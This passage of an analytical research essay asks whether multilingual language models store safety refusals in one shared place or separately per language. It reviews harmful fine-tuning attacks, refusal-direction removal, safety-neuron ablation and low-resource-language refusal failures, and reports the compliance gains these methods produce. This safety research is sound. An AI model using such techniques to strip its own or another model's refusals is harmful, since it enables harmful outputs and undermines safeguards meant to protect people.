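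Conversely, a model can lose safe behavior equally across languages even when it stores its values separately for each. Suppose a model has two entirely separate stores, one for each language, and each gives a margin of 3, or 95% refusal. Fine-tuning on cheerful, helpful answers leaves both stores unchanged but adds a general tendency to answer, which is the only thing the two languages share. This tendency lowers every margin by 2, so refusals fall to 73% in both languages.

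### Losses in opposite directions

We learn more if the same fine-tuning makes a model refuse more in language A and less in language B. Suppose refusal in every language depends on one shared quantity $s$, so that the refusal rates in A and B are $f_A(s)$ and $f_B(s)$. The functions can have any shape, as long as each rises with $s$ and fine-tuning doesn't change them. A change in $s$ then can't move the two rates in opposite directions, so the model's refusals can't depend on $s$ in this way.

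Psychologists developed this argument for human tasks. *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes* (Dunn and Kirsner, 1988) proposed looking for a "reversed association", a relation between performance on two tasks that rises in some places and falls in others. *Beyond Existence* (Kadlec and van Rooij) showed how the inference depends on what researchers assume about the effect of a process on each task. If strengthening a process might improve one task and worsen the other, a single case of performance moving in opposite directions doesn't rule out a single process. Researchers then also need a comparison in which performance on both tasks moves in the same direction. If strengthening a process always improves both tasks, one case of opposite movement is enough to reject a single process. This stricter assumption seems reasonable for refusals, because a stronger store of alignment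 shouldn't make a model refuse less in Hindi.

The argument needs results in at least two test languages. *How to discover modules in mind and brain* (Henson, 2011) shows that, with only one measure, even a crossover between two experimental factors could come from a single module that responds nonlinearly to its inputs. Differences between training languages on the English tests therefore can't show how many stores there are without results from tests in the training languages as well.

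Gemma-3-4B seems to show the informative pattern, in that compliance generally fell in English but rose in the training language, fourfold for Portuguese. However, Hawkins and colleagues present this model's rates only as charts, in both the main text and the appendix, and describe the fall in English as a general tendency. The results are therefore clear enough to show that compliance moved in opposite directions across the languages as a group, but not exactly how far it moved for any one of them.

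After the gentler run of Hindi training, Llama-3.2-1B's compliance was higher in both languages, though by only 2.3 points in Hindi. After the main run, it was higher still in English but well below its original level in Hindi. The original model and the two runs therefore form a full reversed association, since the two rates move together in the first step and in opposite directions in the second. The first step is less certain because, with 440 requests, a rate near 23% has a sampling error of about two points. The small rise in Hindi could therefore be chance, but the later fall is much too large to be.

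Qwen3-0.6B shows a weaker version of this pattern after Portuguese training. Compliance fell in both languages in the gentler run. Compared with that run, compliance in the main run was 3.9 points higher in English and 4.9 points lower in Portuguese. The model also showed signs of breaking down, so the result is weak evidence.

Anyone looking through six models and eight languages will find some small opposite movements by chance. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* describes a network with a single mechanism in which apparent evidence of two mechanisms came from the two tails of a bell curve. Hawkins and colleagues averaged over three random seeds, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

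### How a single store could survive

The simplest escape is a change in fluency, since an answer counts as compliance only if it is usable. If $r$ is the refusal rate and $u$ is the share of the remaining answers that are usable, then the compliance rate is

$$c = u\,(1-r)$$

Portuguese training could raise $u$ in Portuguese while slightly strengthening a single store shared by all languages. Compliance would then rise in Portuguese and fall in English without a second store.

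Under this explanation, if refusals in Portuguese didn't become rarer, a fourfold rise in $c$ requires at least a fourfold rise in $u$. At most a quarter of the original Gemma-3-4B's non-refusing Portuguese answers could then have been usable, which is a high failure rate for a model whose developer lists Portuguese as a supported language. In the Llama case, the model's Hindi would instead have to get worse while the store weakened. The usable share would have to fall by at least 40% of its original value to bring Hindi compliance down from 23.0% to 13.7%.

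Hawkins and colleagues checked for changes in language ability by measuring perplexity on Wikipedia articles in each training language. Perplexity is lower the better a model predicts a text. Only training in Irish produced consistently unusual results, which counts against a dramatic improvement in Gemma's Portuguese or a collapse in Llama's Hindi. Translation errors are also an unlikely explanation, since translation rarely changed the meaning of the answers in Portuguese or Hindi. Still, predicting encyclopedia articles is a different task from answering instructions, and Llama-3.2-1B's general exam scores fell as its English compliance rose.

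The models also occasionally answered English requests in the language of the fine-tuning data, which could slightly distort the English rates. This happened in a small proportion of cases, and less often in larger models.

A more direct check would be to give each model harmless requests in Portuguese before and after fine-tuning. If usable answers also rose fourfold, fluency would explain the result. Hawkins and colleagues made this comparison only in English. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) argues that studies should tie fine-tuning to a specific capability goal, because arbitrary training choices otherwise make safety results hard to interpret or compare. For the multilingual case, that could mean comparing models that are equally skilled in Portuguese.

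Changes in comprehension are a harder problem. Training in Portuguese may change how the model reads a harmful Portuguese request, so that the request gets a lower harmfulness score. The store stays the same but the function $f_B$ changes, as we would expect on the access view, and this breaks one of the argument's assumptions. Opposite movements therefore count against the simplest form of the shared view, but much less against the access view.

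A shared store may also contain more than one adjustable quantity. Suppose refusal depends on how well the model recognizes harm, $H$, and on how cautious it is once it has recognized it, $C$. All languages use both, but in different proportions:

$$m_{\text{English}} = H + \tfrac{1}{2}C, \qquad m_{\text{Portuguese}} = \tfrac{1}{2}H + C$$

If fine-tuning raises $H$ by 2 and lowers $C$ by 2, the margin rises by 1 in English and falls by 1 in Portuguese, even though neither quantity is specific to a language. Kadlec and van Rooij make the general point with a list of seven possible models. A reversed association rules out only the single-process model if both tasks respond to their processes in a consistent direction but the processes can be related in any way. In several of the other six models, both tasks draw on the same two processes. These processes don't have to vary independently, although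 Dunn and Kirsner had thought they did.

If the opposite movements in Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-1B are real, they show that more than one thing changed, but not that one of those things was a store of values specific to Portuguese or Hindi.

### The same problem in neuropsychology

Neuropsychologists have long tried to infer how the mind is organized from which abilities brain damage impairs. Their classic evidence is the double dissociation, in which one patient does much better on task 1 than on task 2 and another patient shows the reverse. Bullinaria describes two patients with reading disorders, one who could read 55% of abstract words but only 36% of concrete ones, and another who could read 67% of concrete words but only 13% of abstract ones. The natural explanation is that the brain has separate components for the two kinds of word.

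Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, reproduced this kind of split in an artificial network with no separate components for abstract and concrete words. Damage to the connections from spelling toward meaning mostly harmed abstract words. Damage to a set of connections that helped the network settle on a meaning mostly harmed concrete words, which had richer meanings and relied more on those connections. Bullinaria accepts the result but thinks the dispute is largely about the word "module", because the two sets of connections contributed differently to the two kinds of word.

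Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, used a simpler design with only two groups of units, one for spelling and one for meaning. They trained ten networks on 80 words, made ten copies of each and removed between 10% and 80% of the connections at random. Damage to the spelling-to-meaning connections usually hurt abstract words more, but at every level of damage it hurt concrete words more in some copies.

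These results apply to claims that training in either of two languages mainly harms refusals in that language. This pattern, called a double dissociation, is weaker evidence of separate storage than refusals rising in one language while falling in the other, because both languages may still be losing refusals. A single resource that two tasks use at different rates can also produce it, as in the invented example where A overtook B as the fragile language. Something similar may explain why the order of English and Hindi reversed between the two runs of Gemma-3-1B. But that explanation requires Hindi compliance to level off at about 43% while English compliance keeps climbing, and the plain logistic curve has no such plateau.

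Bilingual people with aphasia, a loss of language caused by a stroke or other brain injury, provide an even closer parallel. They don't always recover both languages equally. *Acquired Language Disorders in Bilinguals* describes a 1977 classification by the linguist Michel Paradis that includes parallel impairment of both languages, impairment of only one, and "antagonistic" cases, in which one language improves as the other gets worse.

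Some early researchers concluded that each language must occupy its own part of the brain. Paradis rejects this conclusion in *What Bilingual Aphasia Tells Us About Language Processing in the Unilingual Brain* because some patients alternate between which language they can speak. If a patient can speak French but not Arabic on Monday, and Arabic but not French on Tuesday, the injury can't have destroyed the tissue that stores Arabic. Paradis suggests instead that the language is still stored but temporarily inaccessible, because damage has raised the amount of stimulation it needs before the patient can use it.

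That sounds like the access view, but Paradis still holds that each language forms a subsystem within a larger language system, because injury can impair one selectively. Both ideas can be true, and the matter is still open. Chen, Marte and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence for an integrated bilingual language system from discourse tasks in aphasia*, argue for integration but describe the extent of sharing as a topic of ongoing debate. The alternating patients do show that the course of recovery can reveal things that the size of the loss can't, because a language that returns without relearning was still stored while the patient couldn't use it.

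### Finding a location doesn't settle the matter

Researchers can open up a language model and change chosen parts, which they can't do with a patient. This helps, but the place where a change works may still not be where the model stores something. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) examines the common practice of locating a fact inside a model, editing that place and treating a change in the model's answers as confirmation of the location. A successful edit doesn't show that the place was necessary, that it was the best place to edit, or that edits work better where the localization is stronger. The study found surprising differences between what causal localization methods suggest and what happens when researchers edit the model's knowledge.

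If changing a few neurons restores refusals in Hindi, those neurons can influence Hindi refusals, but changing other neurons might work equally well. Fine-tuning could also suppress refusals without changing the place where the model stores them, by changing a later step that turns the decision to refuse into words.

Ablation can also break the whole model if it removes something important. In *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026) looked for parameters that mattered across languages and for others that mattered mainly to English, Chinese or French. ("Alignment" here means the match between a model's activations and the brain activity of people listening to a story, not safety.) Removing the top 1% of the shared group cut the models' ability to predict brain activity by 60%. But it also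 raised the perplexity of one of them, Qwen2.5-7B, from 6.75 to almost 3.8 million, so it could no longer handle ordinary text. A model in that state can't comply with any request, whether or not its values have changed.

Removing parameters tied to one language did more selective damage. It mainly weakened predictions for native speakers of that language, and the models still worked overall. But an ablation would support the language-bound view only if it removed refusals in one language while leaving the model's ordinary skill in that language intact.

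### What each view predicts

The three views imply different results when researchers intervene. The predictions in the table describe each view in a pure form and assume that researchers have allowed for differences in starting margin and fluency. Poppi, Yong and colleagues (2024) studied one such intervention, harmful fine-tuning, in *Towards Understanding the Fragility of Multilingual LLMs against Fine-Tuning Attacks*, which Hawkins and colleagues cite as suggesting that safety may not depend on language. The access and language-bound views are hardest to tell apart after harmless fine-tuning. They differ most over recovery, because under the access view, refusals can return in a language without new safety training in that language.

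| Intervention | Shared view | Access view | Language-bound view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful fine-tuning in one language | Refusals weaken in all languages by similar amounts of margin | Refusals weaken in all languages and disappear first where access is weak | Refusals weaken most in the training language, and some survive elsewhere |
| Harmless fine-tuning in one language | Refusal rates move in the same direction in all languages | Rates can move in opposite directions if training changes one language's access | Rates can move in opposite directions even if access stays the same |
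| Ablation | Removing a component found in one language suppresses refusals in all | The same, but some components affect only how well a language reaches the store | Some components suppress refusals in one language and leave its ordinary skills intact |
| Safety retraining in one language | Refusals return in all languages about equally | Refusals return in all languages, but less where access is weak | Refusals return mainly in the retrained language |
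| Recovery without new safety data in the affected language | Whatever restores refusals in one language restores them in all | Better access is enough to restore refusals | The part that belonged to the affected language stays lost if training has erased it |

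## The view that all languages share one store of alignment

The argument for the shared view starts from the fact that different languages share representations of meaning in a model's middle layers. If safety training attaches refusal to those representations, the model refuses a harmful request in any language that it maps to them, and damage to that refusal should appear in all of those languages.

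Poppi and colleagues first made this argument in 2024 and published it in conference proceedings in April 2025. They called the safety information in a multilingual model "language-agnostic". Later researchers have argued for much the same conclusion using evidence from activations and individual neurons.

### Damage that spreads to every language

Poppi and colleagues fine-tuned two open models, Qwen-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on a small set of harmful requests paired with compliant answers. Each training run used a version of this set in one of nine languages: English, Italian, French, Chinese, Hindi, Bengali, Russian, Arabic or Tagalog. Then they tested the models on harmful requests in all nine. They counted an answer as a violation only if two automatic judges both classified it as harmful, which reduces false alarms but may miss some harmful answers.

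Whichever language they trained in, compliance rose in all the others too. These are the rates for Qwen-2, in percent, before and after harmful fine-tuning in English:

| | English | Italian | Chinese | Bengali | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.0 | 6.1 | 0.0 | 9.0 | 3.4 |
| After | 50.8 | 50.2 | 48.6 | 40.0 | 42.5 |

The fine-tuning data contained no Chinese, yet the rate in Chinese ended up within about two points of the rate in English. And after training in Chinese, Qwen-2 complied more often in English than in Chinese. If each language had its own store of refusals, training in Chinese should have weakened refusals in Chinese the most.

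The purest form of the shared view also predicts that every language loses a similar amount of margin, but the results fit this prediction less well. The log-odds of compliance rose by about 2.7 in Italian, 3.0 in Arabic and 1.9 in Bengali. English and Chinese started at zero compliance, where log-odds are undefined, but even if their true starting rate was 1%, the rise would be about 4.5. Lost skill may explain part of the smaller rise in Bengali. Qwen-2's score on a translated multiple-choice exam fell from 50.5 to 42.0 in Bengali after the English training, while its English and Chinese scores rose slightly.

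A bigger problem with reading the spread as proof of a shared store is that the training may only have added a general tendency to answer, as in the earlier example of a model with two separate stores. Poppi and colleagues therefore then examined the weights.

### Which weights the harmful training changed

Their method, called Safety Information Localization, gives every weight $i$ in the model a score:

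$$\text{score}_i = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\;\left|\left(\theta_i^{\text{after}} - \theta_i^{\text{before}}\right)\cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \theta_i^{\text{before}}}\right|\;\right]$$

The first factor is how far fine-tuning moved the weight. The second is the gradient, which is how steeply the loss $\mathcal{L}$ changes with that weight. The loss measures how unlikely a harmful answer $x$ is under the model, given the request. The product estimates how much moving the weight changed the model's likelihood of giving that answer. For example, a weight that moved by 0.01 where the gradient is 5 scores 0.05. A weight that didn't move scores zero, however much the model's refusals depend on it.

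The score depends on language through $x$. Poppi and colleagues could take the model they had fine-tuned in English, calculate the scores with harmful answers in Italian, and so find the weights whose changes mattered most for Italian. They kept the top 20% of weights for each language and called this selection a mask. For two masks $\gamma_A$ and $\gamma_B$, each containing $k$ weights, the overlap ratio is

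$$\text{SIR}_{A,B} = \frac{|\gamma_A \cap \gamma_B|}{k}$$

and for more languages the numerator counts the weights that appear in every mask. As a baseline, they also made a mask from harmless instructions and answers in the training language. The table gives the overlaps in percent. The column for single languages compares the mask for the training language with the masks for each of four others.

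| Model | Training language | Overlap with other single languages | Overlap with harmless mask | Overlap of all five languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2 | English | 61.5 to 90.5 | 36.2 | 45.8 |
| Qwen-2 | Italian | 54.3 to 83.4 | 36.1 | 44.2 |
| Qwen-2 | Chinese | 50.4 to 84.6 | 36.9 | 40.7 |
| Llama-3.1 | English | 98.9 | 49.5 | 97.9 |
| Llama-3.1 | French | 67.2 to 69.3 | 52.7 | 59.5 |
| Llama-3.1 | Hindi | 66.7 to 71.2 | 50.8 | 57.0 |

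Two random masks of this size would overlap by 20%. Five independent ones would overlap by 0.16%, since a weight in one mask has a one-in-five chance of being in each of the other four, and $0.2^4 = 0.0016$. The 59.5% for Llama trained in French is far higher than that.

But the masks aren't independent, because all the masks from one fine-tuned model use the same first factor. A weight that fine-tuning changed a lot therefore tends to score high in every language, so the method itself produces some overlap. The harmless mask uses that factor too, so its overlap, 52.7% in the same model, is a much better baseline than chance.

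The gap between 59.5% and 52.7% understates the evidence, though, because it compares five masks with two, and adding masks can only shrink the overlap. When only pairs are compared, the French mask overlaps with the other languages' masks by 67% to 69%, about 15 points more than with the harmless one. That difference is real, but it could have causes other than a shared store of safety. The masks for different languages came from translations of the same few harmful answers, while the harmless mask came from unrelated text, so similar content may account for some of the extra overlap. Poppi and colleagues also don't report how far harmless masks in different languages overlap with each other. If the harmless masks for French and Hindi also overlapped by 68%, the result would only confirm that languages share much of the model in general.

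Taken at face value, the Qwen-2 numbers suggest that languages share part of their alignment. In the model trained in English, the English mask overlaps more with the Italian mask (90.5%) than with the Arabic one (61.5%). After training in Chinese, about half of the Bengali and Arabic masks lie outside the Chinese mask. This fits the paper's more careful claim that at least part of a model's safety knowledge doesn't depend on language.

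The English row for Llama-3.1 looks like far stronger support. Poppi and colleagues connect it to Wendler and colleagues' finding that the concept space of Llama models lies closer to English. Their explanation may be right, but it is odd that French, Hindi, Russian and Tagalog all have exactly 98.9% overlap with English, when training in French or Hindi gives figures around 70%. The English row needs to be replicated before anyone relies heavily on it.

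Poppi and colleagues got better evidence by copying weights. They gave the weights shared by the English and Italian masks their fine-tuned values in the original model and left the other weights unchanged. Compliance in English rose about as high as in the fully fine-tuned model. When they copied the weights from the harmless mask instead, the model stayed safe. Both selections favor weights that fine-tuning moved, so that can't explain the difference. The weights in the harmful masks therefore affect refusals, at least in English, the language of this test.

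The changes also increased compliance with harmful requests in Turkish, which had not been used to choose them. Other developers had adapted Llama-3.1 to Turkish, and the adapted model complied with 2.9% of harmful requests in Turkish and 0.9% in English. After Poppi and colleagues copied in the changes common to their five languages, the rates rose to 19.4% and 25.7%. The effect of the changes therefore doesn't depend on something specific to the languages used to find them.

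### Freezing the located weights

In a further experiment, Poppi and colleagues froze the weights common to all five masks, so that training couldn't change them, and repeated the harmful fine-tuning. They then located a new set of weights and copied it into the original model. The table gives the resulting compliance rates for Qwen-2, in percent.

| Weights copied into the original model | English | Italian | Chinese | Bengali | Arabic |
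|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set located without freezing | 31.7 | 22.5 | 20.0 | 29.8 | 23.8 |
| Set located after freezing | 30.5 | 23.2 | 16.2 | 30.8 | 17.5 |

The two sets had nearly the same effect in most of the languages, even though they have no weights in common. The lack of overlap is uninformative by itself, because a frozen weight doesn't change and therefore scores zero. Poppi and colleagues take the similar effect as support for the "alternative pathways" hypothesis, which other researchers had proposed to explain why freezing safety-critical weights doesn't prevent this kind of damage.

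Fine-tuning broke down the model's refusals even though these weights were frozen, which also casts doubt on the idea that the method finds where a model stores its safety. If the frozen weights were the store, the new changes must have bypassed or overridden it. But if fine-tuning can override a store without changing it, the weights located the first time may have been an override too. The score finds what training changed, which may not be where the model stores its refusals.

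The overlap ratio also changed unexpectedly after freezing. For Qwen-2, the overlap among all five languages rose from 41–46% to 99.9%. Poppi and colleagues suggest that few safety-related weights were left, so the languages had to rely on the same ones. But if the ratio measured how much safety knowledge the languages share, freezing the most widely shared weights should have lowered it.

Poppi and colleagues compared their score with an older one, SNIP, which would suit the question of storage better. SNIP multiplies the gradient by the weight instead of by its change during fine-tuning, to estimate the effect of setting the weight to zero. It needs no fine-tuned model, so its masks wouldn't have a training run in common. They found SNIP less efficient at picking weights to copy, and they don't report how its masks overlap across languages.

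### One refusal direction for many languages

Activations provide a different kind of evidence. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, adopted a method that Arditi and colleagues had developed for English the year before. It compares a model's average activations on harmful and harmless prompts:

$$r = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{p\,\in D_{\text{harmful}}} a_{\ell}(p)\;-\;\frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{p\,\in D_{\text{harmless}}} a_{\ell}(p)$$

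Here $a_{\ell}(p)$ is the list of activations after layer $\ell$ at a position near the end of prompt $p$. Features that the two groups of prompts share, such as being instructions in German, largely cancel out, leaving a direction that separates the groups. Different layers and positions give different candidate directions. The researchers discard any candidate whose removal noticeably changes the model's other output, then keep the one whose removal reduces refusals most.

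To remove the refusal direction, researchers subtract the part of each activation that lies along it. If each activation had only two numbers and the refusal direction were the first axis, this would turn (3, 2) into (0, 2). Researchers can also add the direction to the activations, which should make the model refuse more.

Wang and colleagues translated harmful and harmless prompts into 13 languages besides English: Arabic, Chinese, Dutch, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Polish, Russian, Spanish, Thai and Yoruba. They first found the refusal direction using only English prompts and removed it while the models answered 572 harmful requests in each language. Compliance rose substantially in all 14 languages and in every model they tested, from the Yi, Qwen, Llama and Gemma families.

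A direction found with English prompts might work in every language only because models rely on English internally. To test this, the researchers found separate directions using German, Chinese and Thai prompts and removed each from three models. Removing any one of them almost eliminated refusals in the other languages, bringing compliance close to 90% or above. Before the removal, Gemma-2-9B complied with 0.4% of the requests in English, 1.4% in German and 4.5% in Thai. Directions from Japanese, Korean and Russian also transferred well. The main exception was Yoruba, in which the models refused few requests to begin with.

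Adding a direction had the opposite effect. With the English direction added, Gemma-2-9B's compliance fell to zero in most languages. The directions for different languages are also roughly parallel. Wang and colleagues compared them using cosine similarity, which is 1 for lists of numbers that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity was consistently high at the layers the directions came from.

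This is stronger evidence than the overlapping masks. The researchers calculated each language's direction separately, without a shared fine-tuned model, so the directions' agreement can't be due to a common factor like the one in the masks. They also checked for general damage to the model. The table compares Llama-3.1-8B before and after removing the English direction, and after removing two rejected candidates from other layers or positions.

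| Llama-3.1-8B | Refusal rate | General exam (MMLU) | Science questions (ARC) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.99 | 68.5 | 52.4 | 8.65 |
| Without the refusal direction | 0.02 | 68.0 | 52.5 | 8.71 |
| Without rejected candidate 1 | 1.00 | 65.8 | 49.6 | 9.17 |
| Without rejected candidate 2 | 0.55 | 66.0 | 32.8 | 9.21 |

Removing the refusal direction eliminated refusals and left other abilities almost unchanged, while removing the other candidates did more damage and had less effect on refusals. The comparison slightly favors the refusal direction, since the researchers had already filtered out directions with large side effects. It also covers only one model. Sample answers from Gemma-2-9B in the other languages remain fluent after removal. In a Korean example, the model stopped refusing but turned the harmful request into something benign, so an answer without a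 refusal isn't always harmful. Wang and colleagues say such cases are relatively rare.

The result depends on how the researchers chose the prompts. Before calculating a language's direction, they dropped the harmful prompts that the model wasn't inclined to refuse. The Thai direction therefore describes what happens when the model does refuse in Thai. The experiments establish that refusals in many languages, when they occur, depend on the same direction, but not that a harmful request triggers it equally well in every language. The access view needs only the first of these claims.

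A defender of the language-bound view could also reply that a model might recognize harmful requests in Thai with one set of components and in German with another, with both sets producing the same signal to decline. Removing that signal would end refusals in both languages, even though the model recognizes harm separately in each. Wang and colleagues cite work showing that models encode harmfulness and refusal differently, and they say their own analysis concerns what happens after the model identifies harm. So the case that languages share a means of refusing is very good, at least for languages in which the models already refuse reliably, but the case that they share everything leading up to a refusal is weaker.

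### Shared neurons, a "safety kernel" and shared pathways

Three studies from 2026 look for the shared store in small groups of neurons. All three tested Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B and found groups whose removal makes the models comply more across languages.

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Transfers Safety?*, searched the attention parts of the models, which move information between tokens. They switched off neurons and measured how much the model's output changed, both on harmful requests with refusals and on ordinary requests with normal answers. For each language $L$, they then selected neurons as follows:

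$$\text{Safety}_L = \text{Top}_L(\text{harmful}) \setminus \text{Top}_L(\text{harmless}), \qquad \text{Shared}_L = \text{Safety}_L \cap \text{Safety}_{\text{English}}$$

$\text{Top}_L$ is the most influential 3% of neurons in each layer, and the backslash means "without". More than 90% of the neurons that mattered most for harmless requests also mattered most for harmful ones, so few neurons remain after the subtraction. A shared neuron is among those remaining in both English and the other language, so the shared set differs from language to language.

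Xie, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Kernel*, used a stricter definition and a different part of the model. They looked at the outputs of the feed-forward parts, which process each token separately, and scored each output by how much more active it is on unsafe prompts than on safe ones:

$$\text{SCAR}_i = z\!\left(\frac{\Delta_i}{\rho_i}\right) + z(\Delta_i)$$

$\Delta_i$ is the difference in average activity, $\rho_i$ is the usual spread of that activity, and $z$ puts both terms on a common scale. Xie and colleagues took the 5,000 highest-scoring outputs for each of English, Chinese, Italian, Korean, Thai and Bengali. The safety kernel is the set of outputs that appear in all six lists. It contains 0.12% of the outputs they examined in Qwen3-8B and 0.15% in Llama-3.1-8B, or between a fifth and just over a quarter of each language's list. Six unrelated lists would share almost no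 outputs.

In *Who Bridges Safety?*, Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found feed-forward neurons that contribute to refusals, then looked for connections between pairs of them in neighboring layers. They counted two neurons as connected if they were active together more consistently on harmful prompts than on harmless ones, or if changing the earlier neuron clearly changed the later one. A shared pathway is a connection found in both English and the other language.

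In each study, the researchers disabled the neurons they had found and compared the effect with that of disabling the same number of randomly chosen neurons. The table gives the change in compliance on MultiJail, in percentage points.

| Disabled components | Model | Random set, same size as shared set | Each language's own set | Shared set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention neurons | Qwen3-8B | +1.0 | +32.6 | +11.9 |
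| Attention neurons | Llama-3.1-8B | +1.4 | +36.0 | +5.7 |
| Safety kernel | Qwen3-8B | +1.2 | +60.4 | +52.7 |
| Safety kernel | Llama-3.1-8B | −2.3 | +49.9 | +45.1 |
| Pathways | Qwen3-8B | +0.2 | +33.5 | +35.2 |
| Pathways | Llama-3.1-8B | −2.8 | +17.2 | +9.8 |

The safety kernel is the strongest quantitative evidence for the shared view. Disabling it had almost 90% of the effect of disabling each language's full list of components, though it contained only about a quarter as many or fewer. The kernel also didn't depend much on any one language. Leaving Italian out of the search enlarged it by 4.0% and leaving Bengali out enlarged it by 17.6%, which suggests that Bengali has the least in common with the other languages.

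Zhang, Xie and colleagues describe the safety loss from disabling the shared attention neurons as comparable to the loss from disabling each language's own set, but it was only about a third as large in Qwen3-8B and a sixth as large in Llama-3.1-8B. The comparison is rough because the figures for the languages' own sets include English and those for the shared sets don't. The shared sets are also smaller, so a smaller effect is to be expected. Still, these results are easily consistent with some neurons mattering to refusals in one language and not in English. Testing the language-bound view would require disabling only those neurons, which nobody did.

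### Do the controls rule out general damage?

Disabling the safety kernel in Qwen3-8B raised compliance from 16% to 69%. Total breakdown can't explain that rise, but milder damage is still possible. Disabling these neurons might make a model worse at telling requests apart in general, or might remove other habits it learned in training as an assistant along with its refusals.

The random sets don't settle this, because a neuron chosen at random may do little on the prompts in question, and disabling it would then have little effect of any kind. The researchers selected the other neurons because they respond strongly or influence the output, and disabling influential neurons is likely to cause more damage of every kind.

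Miao and colleagues ran a better control on Qwen3-8B. They chose neurons that also mattered for safety but belonged to no pathway, and matched them to the pathway neurons on importance, activity on unsafe prompts, and how much that activity differed between unsafe and harmless prompts. Disabling the pathway neurons raised compliance by 61.1 points on AdvBench-x, another translated set of harmful requests, and by 36.4 points on MultiJail. Disabling the matched neurons raised it by 9.3 points on AdvBench-x and hardly at all on MultiJail, so strong activity alone can't explain the effect of the pathways.

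Miao and colleagues also disabled neurons more gently than Xie and colleagues, who set the kernel's outputs to zero. Miao and colleagues replaced activations with their averages on harmless prompts, which keeps the values in an ordinary range but may also cause later layers to process a harmful request as if it were harmless. The intervention could then be interfering with the recognition of harm, the decision to refuse, or both.

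One result in the same study could be a sign of wider damage. In Qwen3-8B, disabling only a language's shared pathways raised compliance more than disabling the full set, which includes them. On AdvBench-x, compliance reached 91.7% with the shared pathways disabled and 82.7% with the full set disabled. Some of the neurons outside the shared pathways may work against refusal, but disabling them may also have made more of the answers unusable.

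The exact sizes of all these effects are uncertain because GPT-4o judged the answers. Miao and colleagues compared its verdicts with a second automatic judge's, Llama-Guard-3. The two agreed on 97% of answers in English but on only 65% to 67% in Swahili, Nepali and Bengali. Human raters agreed with GPT-4o on more than 86% of answers on average. Errors of this size probably couldn't produce a jump of 50 points, but they could easily change the order of languages with similar scores.

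The three studies also shouldn't count as independent confirmations, because Fei Shen is an author of all three and several other authors worked on two. They also disagree about where the critical neurons are in the same two models, with one study finding them in the attention parts and the others in the feed-forward parts. All three may be right, because a refusal probably depends on a chain of steps, and breaking any step would stop it. In that case, refusals depend on each group of neurons, but none of the groups has to be where alignment is stored.

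Research on models that process images as well as text suggests that languages share alignment to varying degrees. *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026) reports that safety neurons found in German or Chinese reduced harmful answers in other languages, sometimes more than a language's own neurons did. In French and Spanish, the German neurons worked better than the Chinese ones. The number of shared neurons in a model also depends on how loosely "shared" is defined. *One Anchor for All* (2026) counts a neuron as shared if English has it in common with even one other language, whereas the safety kernel includes only neurons common to all six.

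None of the three neuron studies reports how the models handled harmless tasks while the neurons were disabled. The general exam scores they report come from models given extra safety training instead. When Wang and colleagues removed the refusal direction, refusals in English disappeared while exam scores and answers to ordinary requests held steady. If disabling the neurons had the same effect in each language, general damage would no longer be a serious explanation for the lost refusals.

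## The view that the store is shared but some languages reach it poorly

On the access view, all languages share one store, but harmful requests in some languages activate it too weakly to produce a refusal. The most detailed evidence comes from *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026). It examines whether models that fail to refuse harmful requests in low-resource languages also fail to detect the harm, or detect it without refusing.

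### Fewer refusals, but harm still detectable

Aziz and colleagues took the prompts from Wang and colleagues' study of the refusal direction and extended them to 23 languages with Google Translate. They grouped the languages by their share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Ten high-resource languages each had more than 1%, seven medium-resource languages had between 0.1% and 1%, and six low-resource languages (Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba) had less than 0.1%. The table gives the percentage of prompts that each of three models refused.

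| Model | Harmful, high-resource | Harmful, medium-resource | Harmful, low-resource | Harmless, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.6 | 74.4 | 28.8 | 13.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94.5 | 92.5 | 70.3 | 10.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.5 | 69.8 | 32.5 | 5.9 |
| Average | 87.9 | 78.9 | 43.9 | 9.8 |

With a refusal rate of 43.9%, the other 56.1% of answers may include nonsense as well as compliance, because the judge, GPT-4o-mini, had instructions to count garbled or irrelevant answers as non-refusals unless they clearly declined. Aziz and colleagues take the low refusal rate on harmless prompts as a sign that the failure is specific to safety, but a model that answered everything with nonsense would also refuse very little. When people checked 600 of the low-resource answers, they agreed with the judge on 92.5%. In 32 of the 45 disagreements, the judge had labeled the answer a refusal and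 the person hadn't, so the true refusal rates are probably a little lower.

To look for signs of harm inside the models, Aziz and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction by the same subtraction of averages that gives the refusal direction, using pooled prompts from the ten high-resource languages. Each prompt's harmfulness score is then

$$s(x) = h(x) \cdot \hat{v}$$

where $h(x)$ is the list of activations at the prompt's final token in one layer and $\hat{v}$ is the direction, scaled to length 1. To measure how well the scores separate the two kinds of prompt, they used the AUC (area under the curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

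Most of the 23 languages had an AUC above 0.85, and even the weakest results were far above chance. In several cases, a model separated the prompts well but rarely refused the harmful ones. In all three models, harmful prompts also scored lower in low-resource languages.

These two findings are compatible because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose a model refuses any prompt that scores above 6. In English, three harmful prompts score 10, 9 and 8, and three harmless ones score 3, 2 and 1. In Khmer, the harmful prompts score 5, 4 and 3, and the harmless ones 0, −1 and −2. The AUC is 1 in both languages, but the model refuses every harmful prompt in English and none in Khmer.

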